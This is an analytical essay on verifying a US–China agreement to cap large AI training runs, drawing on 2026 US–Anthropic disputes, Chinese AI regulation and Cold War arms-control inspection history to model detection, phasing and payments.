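Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* describes how one of Anthropic's customers sued but dropped the case once access returned. The lawsuit therefore did not settle whether the letter was legal. A Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

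Other companies noticed, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), argues that the government now decides when companies may release powerful models, without clear authority from Congress. The Center is a liberal group that distrusts Trump, but the order of events supports its argument.

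The June letter only restricted who could use two finished models. Anthropic kept the weights and could continue its research. To enforce a training cap, a government would need to know about a run before it finished, and no federal agency has clear authority to license training.

State laws do not fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws caps training, and the Trump administration wants to override state AI laws, although the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) thinks the attempt may well fail in court.

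### Courts can stop a president

In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth threatened to cut the company off, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. The government cut Anthropic off and labelled it a risk to its supply chain.

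On 27 August a federal judge ruled that this was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) added that national security "is not a blank check" for punishing critics. Fortune (2026) expected the government to fight the ruling. Another court had earlier refused to suspend the label because it was reluctant to manage military purchases during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. American companies therefore have a chance, but no guarantee, of winning against the government.

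If a president imposed a training cap without Congress, the courts might strike it down. In February the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Hunton's *Major Questions Remain About the Major Questions Doctrine* describes a split among the justices over whether measures this important need "clear congressional authorization". The dissenters thought this requirement did not apply to foreign affairs, according to *Meltdown in the Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review. Courts might be more willing to uphold a cap that carried out an agreement with China than a purely domestic one, but Chinese negotiators would still have good reason to ask that Congress pass the cap into law.

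### What Beijing can order

Since 2023, China has required companies to register public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies had registered 796 services by the end of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 by the end of June, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. Regulators can take unregistered services offline. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that the founder of one AI service faces prosecution over pornographic content.

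These rules give Beijing far more control over public chatbots than Washington has. But they focus on public release, so a company that trains a model only for its own researchers may have nothing to register. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January calls for more monitoring of AI risks, but DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes it as a general clause that could lead to further rules.

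Beijing has informal powers too. Many private companies have Communist Party committees, and the state sometimes buys "golden shares", small stakes that give officials a say in a company's decisions. *China still wants to control Big Tech* (He) reports that a fund run by the internet regulator took 1 per cent of an Alibaba media business in January 2023. China Observers, a European research project, doubts that Chinese technology companies have any genuine autonomy.

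Founders control some Chinese AI companies, but their majority stakes offer little protection against the Communist Party. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that founders held 81.6 per cent of DeepSeek and 51.8 per cent of Moonshot's Beijing company, in which government-backed investors held another 18.1 per cent. In November 2020 regulators stopped the finance company Ant Group from selling shares worth about $37 billion, two days before trading was due to begin, although its founder, Jack Ma, was one of China's most famous businessmen.

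Beijing's control over AI companies is limited more by practical problems than by law. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian studied more than 6,000 registration records and found a free-for-all rather than a central plan. MacroPolo, a research group that studies China's economy, notes that some party committees have little influence on business decisions. Officials can stop almost any project they know about, but they may not know what every laboratory is doing. An engineer who wants to please officials also has reason to hide a violation from them.

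### Secret state projects and disobedient companies

Strong control makes it easier for a government to keep its AI companies within a limit, but also to order one of them to break it in secret. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and a company given such an order would probably find it very hard to refuse or complain in public.

Weak government control leaves companies more room to cheat, but outsiders may expose them. Hegseth's threats and Anthropic's emails to the Pentagon became evidence in a lawsuit, so Chinese analysts can read about them. Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it.

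Exposure has limits, though. The group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the rules of the June order's voluntary arrangement (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The rules were still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026).

Bullock and Arnold say in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that California already protects employees who reveal that their company is breaking the law. If Congress turned an AI limit into law, an employee who reported a violation to American officials would probably have this protection, but one who went to a Chinese inspector might be prosecuted for revealing secrets.

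Weak control also does not prevent secret state projects, because a government that cannot force every company to help needs only one willing company. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government punished Anthropic. So China has reason to fear both kinds of violation from the United States.

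The risk of a secret state project should usually raise a rival's demands more than an equal risk of a violation by a company. A state can use military sites, silence its staff and turn the finished model against the rival. A company must also hide from its own government, which may help to stop it. For example, State A might gain 10 if State B complies, but lose 100 from a secret state project and only 40 from a company's violation.

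| What State A fears | Chance | L | Lowest acceptable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret state project | 0.3 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Company violation | 0.3 | 40 | 0.42 |
| Company violation, if others expose half in time | 0.3 | 40 | 0 |
| Company violation, much more likely | 0.6 | 40 | 0.83 |

Weak control can therefore still be the bigger worry if companies are likely enough to cheat. Without help from whistleblowers or reporters, the two requirements are equal when the chance of a company violation is about 0.52. It is also optimistic to assume that half of violations are exposed in time, since the Toshiba case took years to come to light.

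A government that mainly fears losing control of AI will not find the smaller loss of 40 convincing, since a company's escaped model is just as dangerous as a government's. A rival may also expect a company's government to keep whatever the company has built. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act gives Chinese officials some reason to think that Washington would.

A government caught cheating can blame a company. Putnam warned that a negotiator might present a deliberate violation as involuntary, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference. In 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan said on television that he had passed on nuclear secrets without his government's permission. The president pardoned him the next day, and many foreign experts doubted that he had acted alone.

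How a government treats a company caught breaking the limits is some evidence of whether the government was involved. If it prosecutes the managers, gives the rival state the records and destroys the model in front of inspectors, it loses most of what it could have gained by cheating. If it fines the company and keeps the model, the rival should assume it was involved.

A government's past behaviour also affects whether other states believe it when it says it cannot control a company. After June, Chinese officials have less reason to believe an American president who says this, although the August ruling makes the claim more plausible. American officials who think the Chinese Communist Party controls everything will probably blame Beijing for any Chinese company's violation, even if Beijing knew nothing about it.

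### Beyond any one government's reach

A Chinese company can rent American-made chips in Malaysia from a firm based in Singapore. Each of these four countries controls only part of the arrangement. The company could train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations in Malaysia, then copy it to China and finish training it with another 6 × 10^25. The total would exceed a cap of 10^26, but the violation would show only if somebody combined the two sites' records.

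The US government has tried to regulate access to rented chips through export controls, including the rules it issued in November. Mayer Brown's doubts about the June letter concerned access to a model rather than to chips, but a company that rents out computing power could similarly argue that its customers use the chips remotely and nothing leaves the building. A host country could demand customers' names and records more directly, but it might hesitate if a competing country required less information.

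Openly released models are even harder for governments to control. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Nobody could do the same to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, since people around the world can keep copies. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points, but developers lose control once they publish the weights.

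Blocking the publication of open-weight models in advance would be difficult in the United States. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow way to regulate these models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the Constitution protects weights as speech. The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles, but Chinese companies have used open models to win users abroad. Just Security expects that users would move to Chinese models if the United States alone restricted open ones.

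Published weights can also undermine a training cap. Suppose a developer legally uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and publishes its weights. A company in a third country then trains the model further with 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.3 × 10^26 operations, yet neither company exceeded a cap that applies to each run separately. If the cap included earlier training, inspectors would have to find out which model the second company started from, and that company's government might not have signed the agreement.

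## How US and Soviet negotiators narrowed their differences over inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about inspection for most of the Cold War but still signed several arms agreements. In their talks on nuclear tests, long-range missiles and medium-range missiles, they sometimes moved closer on inspection and sometimes chose limits that did not need it.

### Twenty inspections or three?

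In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) describes the scientists' plan for 170 control posts, which they thought would detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Small underground tests were hard to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. Inspectors might have to visit the site to tell the difference, and the scientists did not settle who would decide when a visit was needed.

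The United States wanted the right to inspect any tremor that instruments could not identify, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggested a fixed number of visits a year, with no vote required. He thought the number could be small because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The quota would give the Americans some inspections that Moscow could not veto, while limiting how many foreigners entered the Soviet Union. The two sides argued about its size for the next four years.

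| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | Any unidentified event | None without Soviet consent |
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, then none from November |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped the demand | None |

The Americans would have accepted fewer inspections than they were demanding. SIPRI reports a private fallback of six, while Burr and Montford say that President Kennedy had authorised William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, to settle for five.

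### Was the number technical or political?

American negotiators said the number of inspections was a technical question. Their chief negotiator, Arthur Dean (1963), explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. That would mean 12 inspections a year if the Soviet Union had 60 such events, the most its scientists had claimed, and 20 if it had 100, as the Americans thought possible. The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, rejected any link between the number of inspections and the number of unidentified events. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in January 1963 that inspection was unnecessary and that he was offering two or three visits only for the sake of agreement.

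The American science was also partly wrong. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that earthquakes and explosions were much harder to tell apart than the Geneva scientists had thought. But they had overestimated how often small earthquakes happen in the Soviet Union. The Soviets correctly challenged the figures, but the work was so secret that the Americans took years to find the mistake.

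Better research then brought the American demand down. By February 1963 Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year, according to *Memorandum for the File* (1963), a note by CIA director John McCone published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. One inspection for every five events gives eight to ten inspections a year, which is what the Americans were then asking for. The figures of seven, six and five don't fit that ratio, so they must have been political.

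Foster also thought intelligence might explain half of the unidentified events. Suppose 25 unexplained events remained each year, and inspectors chose among them at random and recognised every test they visited. The table compares their chances of detecting cheating if a country held one secret test or a series of six, about the number McCone said American scientists would need to develop one new kind of bomb.

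| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1 |

Seismologists could help fill in this table, but they could not say which column mattered. Foster's staff thought the Soviets could probably get away with one small test or a few, but not with a useful series. On that view, six inspections looked good, and even three might deter a cautious government, as a growing number of American experts believed, but someone who feared a single test would have found even eight too few.

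The table also rests on the optimistic assumption that inspectors would recognise every test they visited. If they recognised only half, the probability of catching a series of six tests would be 0.32 with three inspections and 0.67 with eight.

### What the numbers hid

The Soviets were the first to suggest unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", in the signatory countries. Foreign scientists would visit them to collect the data and maintain the equipment. Moscow offered three, and the Americans wanted ten. Kennedy objected in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the proposed sites were outside the main earthquake zones, so they might detect more tremors without helping to identify them. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three. But he hoped the boxes would replace most inspections, while the Americans wanted inspections as well.

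The technical talks made some progress. In January 1963 the Soviets handed over a list of 73 seismic stations, and the two sides exchanged data on background noise at possible sites. Moscow ended the talks after ten meetings, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

By then the two sides were arguing publicly over whether to have seven inspections or three, but they had not agreed on what an inspection was, so they were further apart than they appeared. Dean wanted "obligatory" inspections, which the host could not refuse, and thought Kuznetsov was offering only "invitational" ones. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that a tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious, though he admitted it might happen near a secret military site. The two sides also had not settled how to stop inspectors from spying on the way to a site.

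Dean also thought that a quota of three inspections would in practice amount to one. The Americans would never want to use their last inspection, in case something worse happened later in the year, and each time they used one there would be a debate about whether they could use the rest.

The two governments disagreed about what the American offer was. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told Kuznetsov two to four inspections would be enough, and in December 1962 he presented his offer as acceptance of that figure. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

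Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, thinks the world might have had a complete test ban if the United States had agreed to fewer inspections. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough. The two sides had not settled the inspection procedures either, which supports this doubt, as does Khrushchev's later explanation that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". But the Americans never offered to accept three inspections in return for good procedures, so nobody can be sure whether the Soviets would have agreed.

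In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. They finished within two weeks. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes the last exchange, in which the Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions and the Soviets accepted a clause on withdrawal from the treaty.

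According to the former American diplomat James Goodby, Moscow had earlier resisted exempting underground tests, partly because it thought the United States and Britain would have a technical advantage in them. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from American and Soviet tests, but it did little to slow the arms race, and both countries went on to explode hundreds of bombs underground. A ban on large AI training runs could likewise push the work to smaller sites.

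### Missiles that satellites could count

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, both sides had good spy satellites. The Soviets had called satellite photography illegal but stopped objecting in 1963, probably because they had found their own satellites useful. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests that American silence helped. From 1961 to 1978, US officials did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space, so Moscow could tolerate the photography without appearing to give way.

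In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, but the proposal failed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the similar SALT I agreement succeeded in 1972 because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the Soviets were also far behind in 1964 and a freeze would have kept them there.

American and Soviet negotiators chose limits that satellites could check. SALT I froze the number of launchers, such as missile silos, which are large and do not move. Each side accepted that the other would watch it by satellite, and promised not to interfere with those satellites or deliberately hide what the agreement limited. The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both sides added thousands over the next decade.

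SALT II tried to reduce the need for inspection with a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The Soviets therefore did not have to let the Americans look inside each silo. The rule made some counts wrong, because a missile with one warhead could count as a missile with ten.

The Soviets also made concessions on data. Early in SALT I they refused to discuss numbers before the two sides agreed on principles, so the Americans supplied the figures for both countries. For SALT II the Soviets declared 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, 950 for missiles on submarines and 156 heavy bombers. American intelligence already knew most of this, which probably made the declaration easier to give. But it created an agreed starting point for later cuts, and the Americans could compare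 it with their own count. A false declaration would have damaged Moscow's credibility.

The encryption of test data was harder to settle. The Soviets reportedly offered to restrict it in return for a complete ban on cruise missiles. This would have eased a monitoring problem for each side, but the Americans wanted the missiles. The final terms were a compromise. SALT II allowed cruise missiles on bombers, and a protocol banned deploying long-range ones on land or at sea until the end of 1981. Each side could encrypt its test data except where this "impedes verification".

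This wording hid a disagreement about which data the Americans needed. If the Americans had given the Soviets a list, they would have revealed what they could intercept. The same data could help the Americans estimate a missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and Moscow was entitled to hide. In 1984, President Reagan accused the Soviets of breaking the rule. The START treaty of 1991 dealt with the problem by banning nearly all encryption of missile test data and requiring each side to hand over its recordings.

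SIPRI suggests that satellites gained acceptance partly because it is hard to stop them from taking pictures. Radio signals are easy to encode, so the Americans had to bargain for access to unencoded signals, which the Soviets could later withdraw.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on lorries, which made them hard to track by satellite. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" at almost any missile-related site. The Soviets refused because inspectors might learn about missiles that the treaty did not cover.

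Moscow became much more willing to accept inspection after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman use memoirs and Politburo records to show that Soviet political leaders came to believe their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders thought visits might embarrass the armed forces but would not help the Americans defeat them. In September 1986 the Soviet Union also joined a European agreement that let foreign inspectors watch military exercises. Countries could not refuse these inspections, but none had to accept more than three a year, the number Khrushchev had offered in 1963.

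Once Soviet inspectors were likely to come, US officials began to worry about exposing stealth technology, radar and the manufacturing methods of American weapons companies. Even some outside experts who usually supported arms control warned of "Soviets crawling around our most sensitive production facilities". The CIA recommended doing without inspections. Officials eventually concluded that the United States could not accept its own proposal. Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force, says Gorbachev went further towards inspections on demand than Washington was prepared to go.

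Reciprocity was a way to make inspection fair, and it also forced the Americans to work out how much access they really needed.

A change in the limit made it easier to agree on inspection. At one stage each country would have kept 100 warheads on its longer-range INF missiles, so inspectors would have had to count the missiles that remained. In July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up all of these missiles, so anyone who saw even one after the deadline for eliminating them would know that it was a violation.

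The two countries signed the treaty on 8 December 1987 and destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American. Each side could carry out the following inspections:

| Inspection | Rules |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers, 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect |
| Elimination | Watch the other side destroy its missiles |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned activity |
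| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years, then 10 a year for five years |
| Factory gate | Keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant for up to 13 years |

The short-notice quota therefore began at 20 a year, the number Moscow had rejected in 1960. But inspectors could visit only sites that the treaty listed or that a country later declared. They had to give at least 16 hours' notice before arriving, and once they named a site, the host had nine hours to take them there.

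American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, and Soviet inspectors lived outside one at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk was a problem because it also made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked like the banned SS-20's. American engineers designed a scanner that let inspectors check whether a missile leaving the plant was an SS-20 without revealing the SS-25's technical details. Inspectors could also look inside up to eight missile canisters a year.

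This system could not find every missile. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had two dozen SS-23s, a Soviet missile that the treaty banned. Moscow said it had not declared them because it had transferred them before the treaty and no longer owned them. American officials had accepted in advance that the Soviets could hide some missiles. They thought this risk was smaller than the risk of letting Soviet inspectors go anywhere in the United States.

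### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1974 the two countries had agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Soviets preferred to measure them with seismographs, while the Reagan administration wanted to bury a cable near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed shows the size of the explosion.

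The two governments tried both methods together instead of continuing to argue. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Working side by side, the scientists had to solve problems that diplomats could easily have argued about for years. For example, a cable so close to a bomb might pick up electrical signals that revealed the bomb's design, so they used equipment to block those signals.

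A new protocol in 1990 allowed each side to use both methods, and the US Senate approved the treaty that September by 98 votes to 0, sixteen years after its signature. The experiment gave both sides a method they had tried on their own bombs, but neither could learn from it what the other wanted or whether it would cheat. The experiment also came late, when relations were already much better.

### Clever design or better relations?

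A sceptic could argue that the political changes alone narrowed the differences over inspection. On this view, governments find inspections good enough when they want an agreement and find fault with them when they do not. According to *The Theory and the Technology of Verification*, Reagan's insistence on absolute certainty prevented an agreement for six years, and his administration dropped that demand during the INF talks.

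SIPRI, writing before Gorbachev took power, thought that political shifts were far more likely to change attitudes to verification than the other way round. The dates mostly fit this view. The test-ban talks lost their best chance of an early deal in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane two weeks before a summit. The talks recovered after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides and Kennedy had made a conciliatory speech. Soviet factories still had secrets in 1987, as they had in 1982, but by then Gorbachev was in charge.

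But good relations were not enough to settle inspection either. In July 1963 both leaders wanted a treaty but could not agree on a single inspection, so they left out underground tests. In 1987 the two sides had already settled which missiles to ban, but inspection still delayed the INF Treaty until the last stages of the talks. If politics alone explained the dispute, they should have settled it quickly. The American retreat from "anytime, anywhere" inspection is especially hard to explain that way, because Washington was rejecting access that Moscow had become more willing to give.

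The formula shows how inspections and better relations could both be necessary. State A puts the chance of cheating at 0.5 and needs a detection probability of 0.9. Suppose its satellites provide 0.5 and a carefully designed set of inspections would raise this to 0.8, which is still too low. If relations improve and A's estimate of cheating falls to 0.3, it needs only 0.77, which the inspections provide but the satellites alone do not.

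Changing the limit was the negotiators' most reliable tool, since it worked in all three negotiations. It also had the biggest drawback, because whatever they left out continued, whether underground tests or extra warheads. Better satellites helped when weapons were large and stationary. Inspection quotas failed in 1963 and worked in 1987, mainly because the INF negotiators also agreed on where inspectors could go, how soon they would get there and what they could look at.

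## Reciprocity, phasing and payments in an AI agreement

Negotiators who cannot improve detection can still change what an agreement is worth to each side. In the earlier example, State A has G = 10, L = 100 and c = 0.5. It needs a detection probability of 0.9, but its rival will accept only enough inspection for 0.7. At that level, A's expected gain is 5 and its expected loss is 15, so signing would bring an expected net loss of 10.

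An up-front benefit worth 10, such as a trade concession that A keeps whatever happens, would close the gap. A benefit that A received only if the rival complied would have to be worth 20, because A sees only a 0.5 chance of receiving it. The rival could instead leave a deposit with a third country, which A would collect if it caught the rival cheating. A puts the chance of collecting it at 0.35, so the deposit would have to be about 29. An honest rival should get all of it back, so it might prefer a large deposit to a smaller gift. But it would worry that A might accuse it falsely to collect the money.

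The two sides could also start with a smaller agreement. This lowers the detection probability a side needs only if it shrinks the feared loss proportionally more than the gain. If the first stage cut both to a tenth, A would gain 1 or lose 10 and would still need a detection probability of 0.9, although a benefit worth only 1 would be enough to persuade it to sign. If the first stage offered a gain of 5 and a loss of 15, A would need only 0.67 and could sign with the 0.7 available.

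A six-month pause might reduce the loss that states fear from undetected cheating. A secret project working at a quarter of the normal pace would gain only six weeks on the leader, which a leader six months ahead can tolerate. Safety researchers on both sides would meanwhile have half a year to catch up. But if the two sides kept renewing the pause without improving the monitoring, the feared loss would grow again.

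### When equal inspections are unequal

Reciprocity is the least burdensome of these tools because neither side has to give the other anything. Each side accepts the same inspections it demands, which discourages both from demanding too much, as the United States found in the INF talks. But the same rule can affect two countries very differently.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study of American technology controls published on 2 December 2026, implies that the United States will have roughly six times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms can use. If the number of sites followed the same ratio, the United States might have 300 and China 50. If each country then made 20 random visits a year to the other's sites, any given Chinese site would have a 40% chance of being visited and any given American site about 7%, which Beijing could fairly call a bad deal. To make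 the chances equal, the United States would have to admit 120 visits a year, and American senators could fairly complain that this is six times as many as China would admit.

A better rule would give each side the same chance of catching a violation of the same size. Negotiators would then argue about detection probabilities, which engineers can partly test, and derive the number of visits from them.

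The two countries also fear different inspections, so China could accept chip counts in exchange for checks on what American chips compute. The United States would probably also have to promise not to use the counts to enforce its export controls, which would mean losing evidence against smugglers. Because a later president might break that promise, inspectors should report only totals and keep serial numbers to themselves.

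### Steps, triggers and a way back

Phasing lets a state test its rival while the state still has little to lose. Information exchange is the easiest first step, because neither side has to admit inspectors. MacCarthy and Schonander describe a dialogue, separate from any negotiation, in which each side explains how it identifies and reduces particular risks and gives the other regular updates. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September could be part of such an exchange. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the channel would cover AI incidents that threaten national security.

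The later steps could look like this:

| Step | What each side does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanges test methods and reports serious incidents | Six months of reports that fit other evidence |
| 2 | Declares its large data centres and chips | No large gap between the declaration and the other side's intelligence |
| 3 | Admits inspectors to count chips, and pauses large training runs for six months | No unexplained missing chips, and inspectors find most mock violations |
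| 4 | Accepts checks on what the chips compute, under a longer limit | A review every six months |

This order fits what governments can check. *Verification for International AI Governance* judges that states could share knowledge of AI risks under a verifiable agreement today, within political limits. It judges that they could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

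The conditions should be specific enough that both sides would agree on whether they had been met. For example, a condition could be that inspectors found 18 of 20 mock violations, rather than that they made "sufficient progress", which the two sides would dispute. The shared warning signs and brakes in Wagman's proposed pact should be just as specific. If one side refuses inspectors entry to a site, for example, the agreement might let the other side resume training after 30 days. A state also needs a way to reduce its commitments without leaving the agreement. If the checks in step 4 stop working, both sides could return to counting chips and a shorter pause while engineers repair the checks.

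A clean first stage is useful evidence only if rivals that plan to cheat would do so during it. If every such rival cheated at once, and inspectors caught 70 per cent of them, a clean record would lower A's estimate of the probability of cheating from 0.5 to 0.23. A would then need a detection probability of at least 0.67 to accept the full agreement. If half of them waited for the full agreement, when cheating would gain them more, the estimate would fall only to 0.39 and A would need a detection probability of at least 0.85. If all of them waited, the estimate would stay at 0.5.

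Review dates matter because monitoring that is good enough in the first month may be too weak two years later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader, because much of its progress comes from copying, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. One that starts a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.7.

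In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1.0. A country that inspectors catch cheating in time ends up in the race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, since cheating is then worth about as much as complying (0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5). Keeping the chance at 32 per cent becomes more expensive as the time for catching a cheat shrinks. After 18.9 months, it costs more than either country gains from the agreement. This limit comes after 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its laboratories. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months.

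These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration and on the assumption that being overtaken is a disaster even if it is temporary. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out a 36-month pause while its rival cheated from the start would still be first to reach AI better than the top human experts. A 32 per cent chance of detection would also do little to reassure State A, because a rival that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three. But the reason for regular reviews still holds. AI Futures has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, and an agreement of that length would need several reviews, each with the power to tighten the monitoring or end the pause.

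### Paying Iran and the former Soviet states

Governments have paid for nuclear restraint before, with mixed results. In November 2013 Iran agreed to freeze parts of its nuclear programme in return for about $7 billion in sanctions relief, including $4.2 billion of its own frozen money, which it received in instalments. This interim deal gave Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China time to negotiate a larger one, which they completed in July 2015.

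Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and its stock of enriched uranium by about 98 per cent, to 300 kilograms. It also accepted continuous monitoring at its main nuclear sites. If Iran disputed a request to enter any other site, a fixed procedure would settle the dispute within 24 days. The main sanctions relief came in January 2016, only after IAEA inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the cuts. The relief released roughly $100 billion in frozen assets, of which the US Treasury thought Iran could freely use a little over half. Iran's oil exports also roughly doubled.

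The inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal. Opponents in Washington complained that Iran could spend the money on missiles and armed groups abroad, and that important limits would expire after 10 or 15 years. In May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and brought back American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

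The Iran nuclear deal protected the two sides unequally. If Iran cheated, any of the other parties could restore UN sanctions and no veto could stop them, as the Europeans did in 2025. If the United States walked away, Iran's only real remedy was to restart its programme. If a new American president abandoned an AI agreement after inspectors had seen China's data centres, China could not take back what the inspectors had learned. Chinese leaders would have good reason to ask what they would receive in that case.

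The United States had more lasting success with the former Soviet states. In late 1991 Congress set aside up to $400 million to help them secure and destroy weapons, and it provided roughly the same amount each year for two decades. Sam Nunn, who had bargained with Carter over SALT II, created the programme with the Republican senator Richard Lugar. By 2013 it had helped take more than 7,600 warheads out of service and destroy more than 900 long-range land-based missiles. Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in stages, and received fuel for its nuclear power stations in return. It sent the last warheads in 1996.

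Most of the American money paid for equipment and contractors instead of going to governments as cash, so it was harder to divert. The aid could still free Russian money for new weapons, and some of it was wasted. The United States spent nearly $100 million on a plant to dispose of rocket fuel, but Russia had meanwhile used the fuel for space launches. Ukraine also received a promise from Russia to respect its borders, but Russia broke that promise in 2014.

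American aid worked best when it paid for something irreversible, such as cutting up a bomber. AI offers few opportunities of this kind, because deleting a model's weights does little to prove that no copies remain. Buying chips and destroying them would come closest, and a government could pay its rival for each undeclared chip the rival handed over.

### Which payments would help a cheat?

Advanced chips are the obvious payment to offer China, but also the most dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Paying in chips could therefore raise the detection probability that the United States requires by more than the inspections China accepts in return would raise the actual probability.

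Renting out computing power is safer because the owner can switch it off, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. Rhodium examined a policy of letting Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. It expects the American advantage to fall from about sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold in 2030, depending on how many chips China can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Washington could then offer more chips to countries that accepted more checks.

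In December 2025 Trump instead announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), the Chinese authorities reportedly planned to restrict some purchases. If Beijing still prefers its own chips, it will not give up much secrecy in exchange for American ones.

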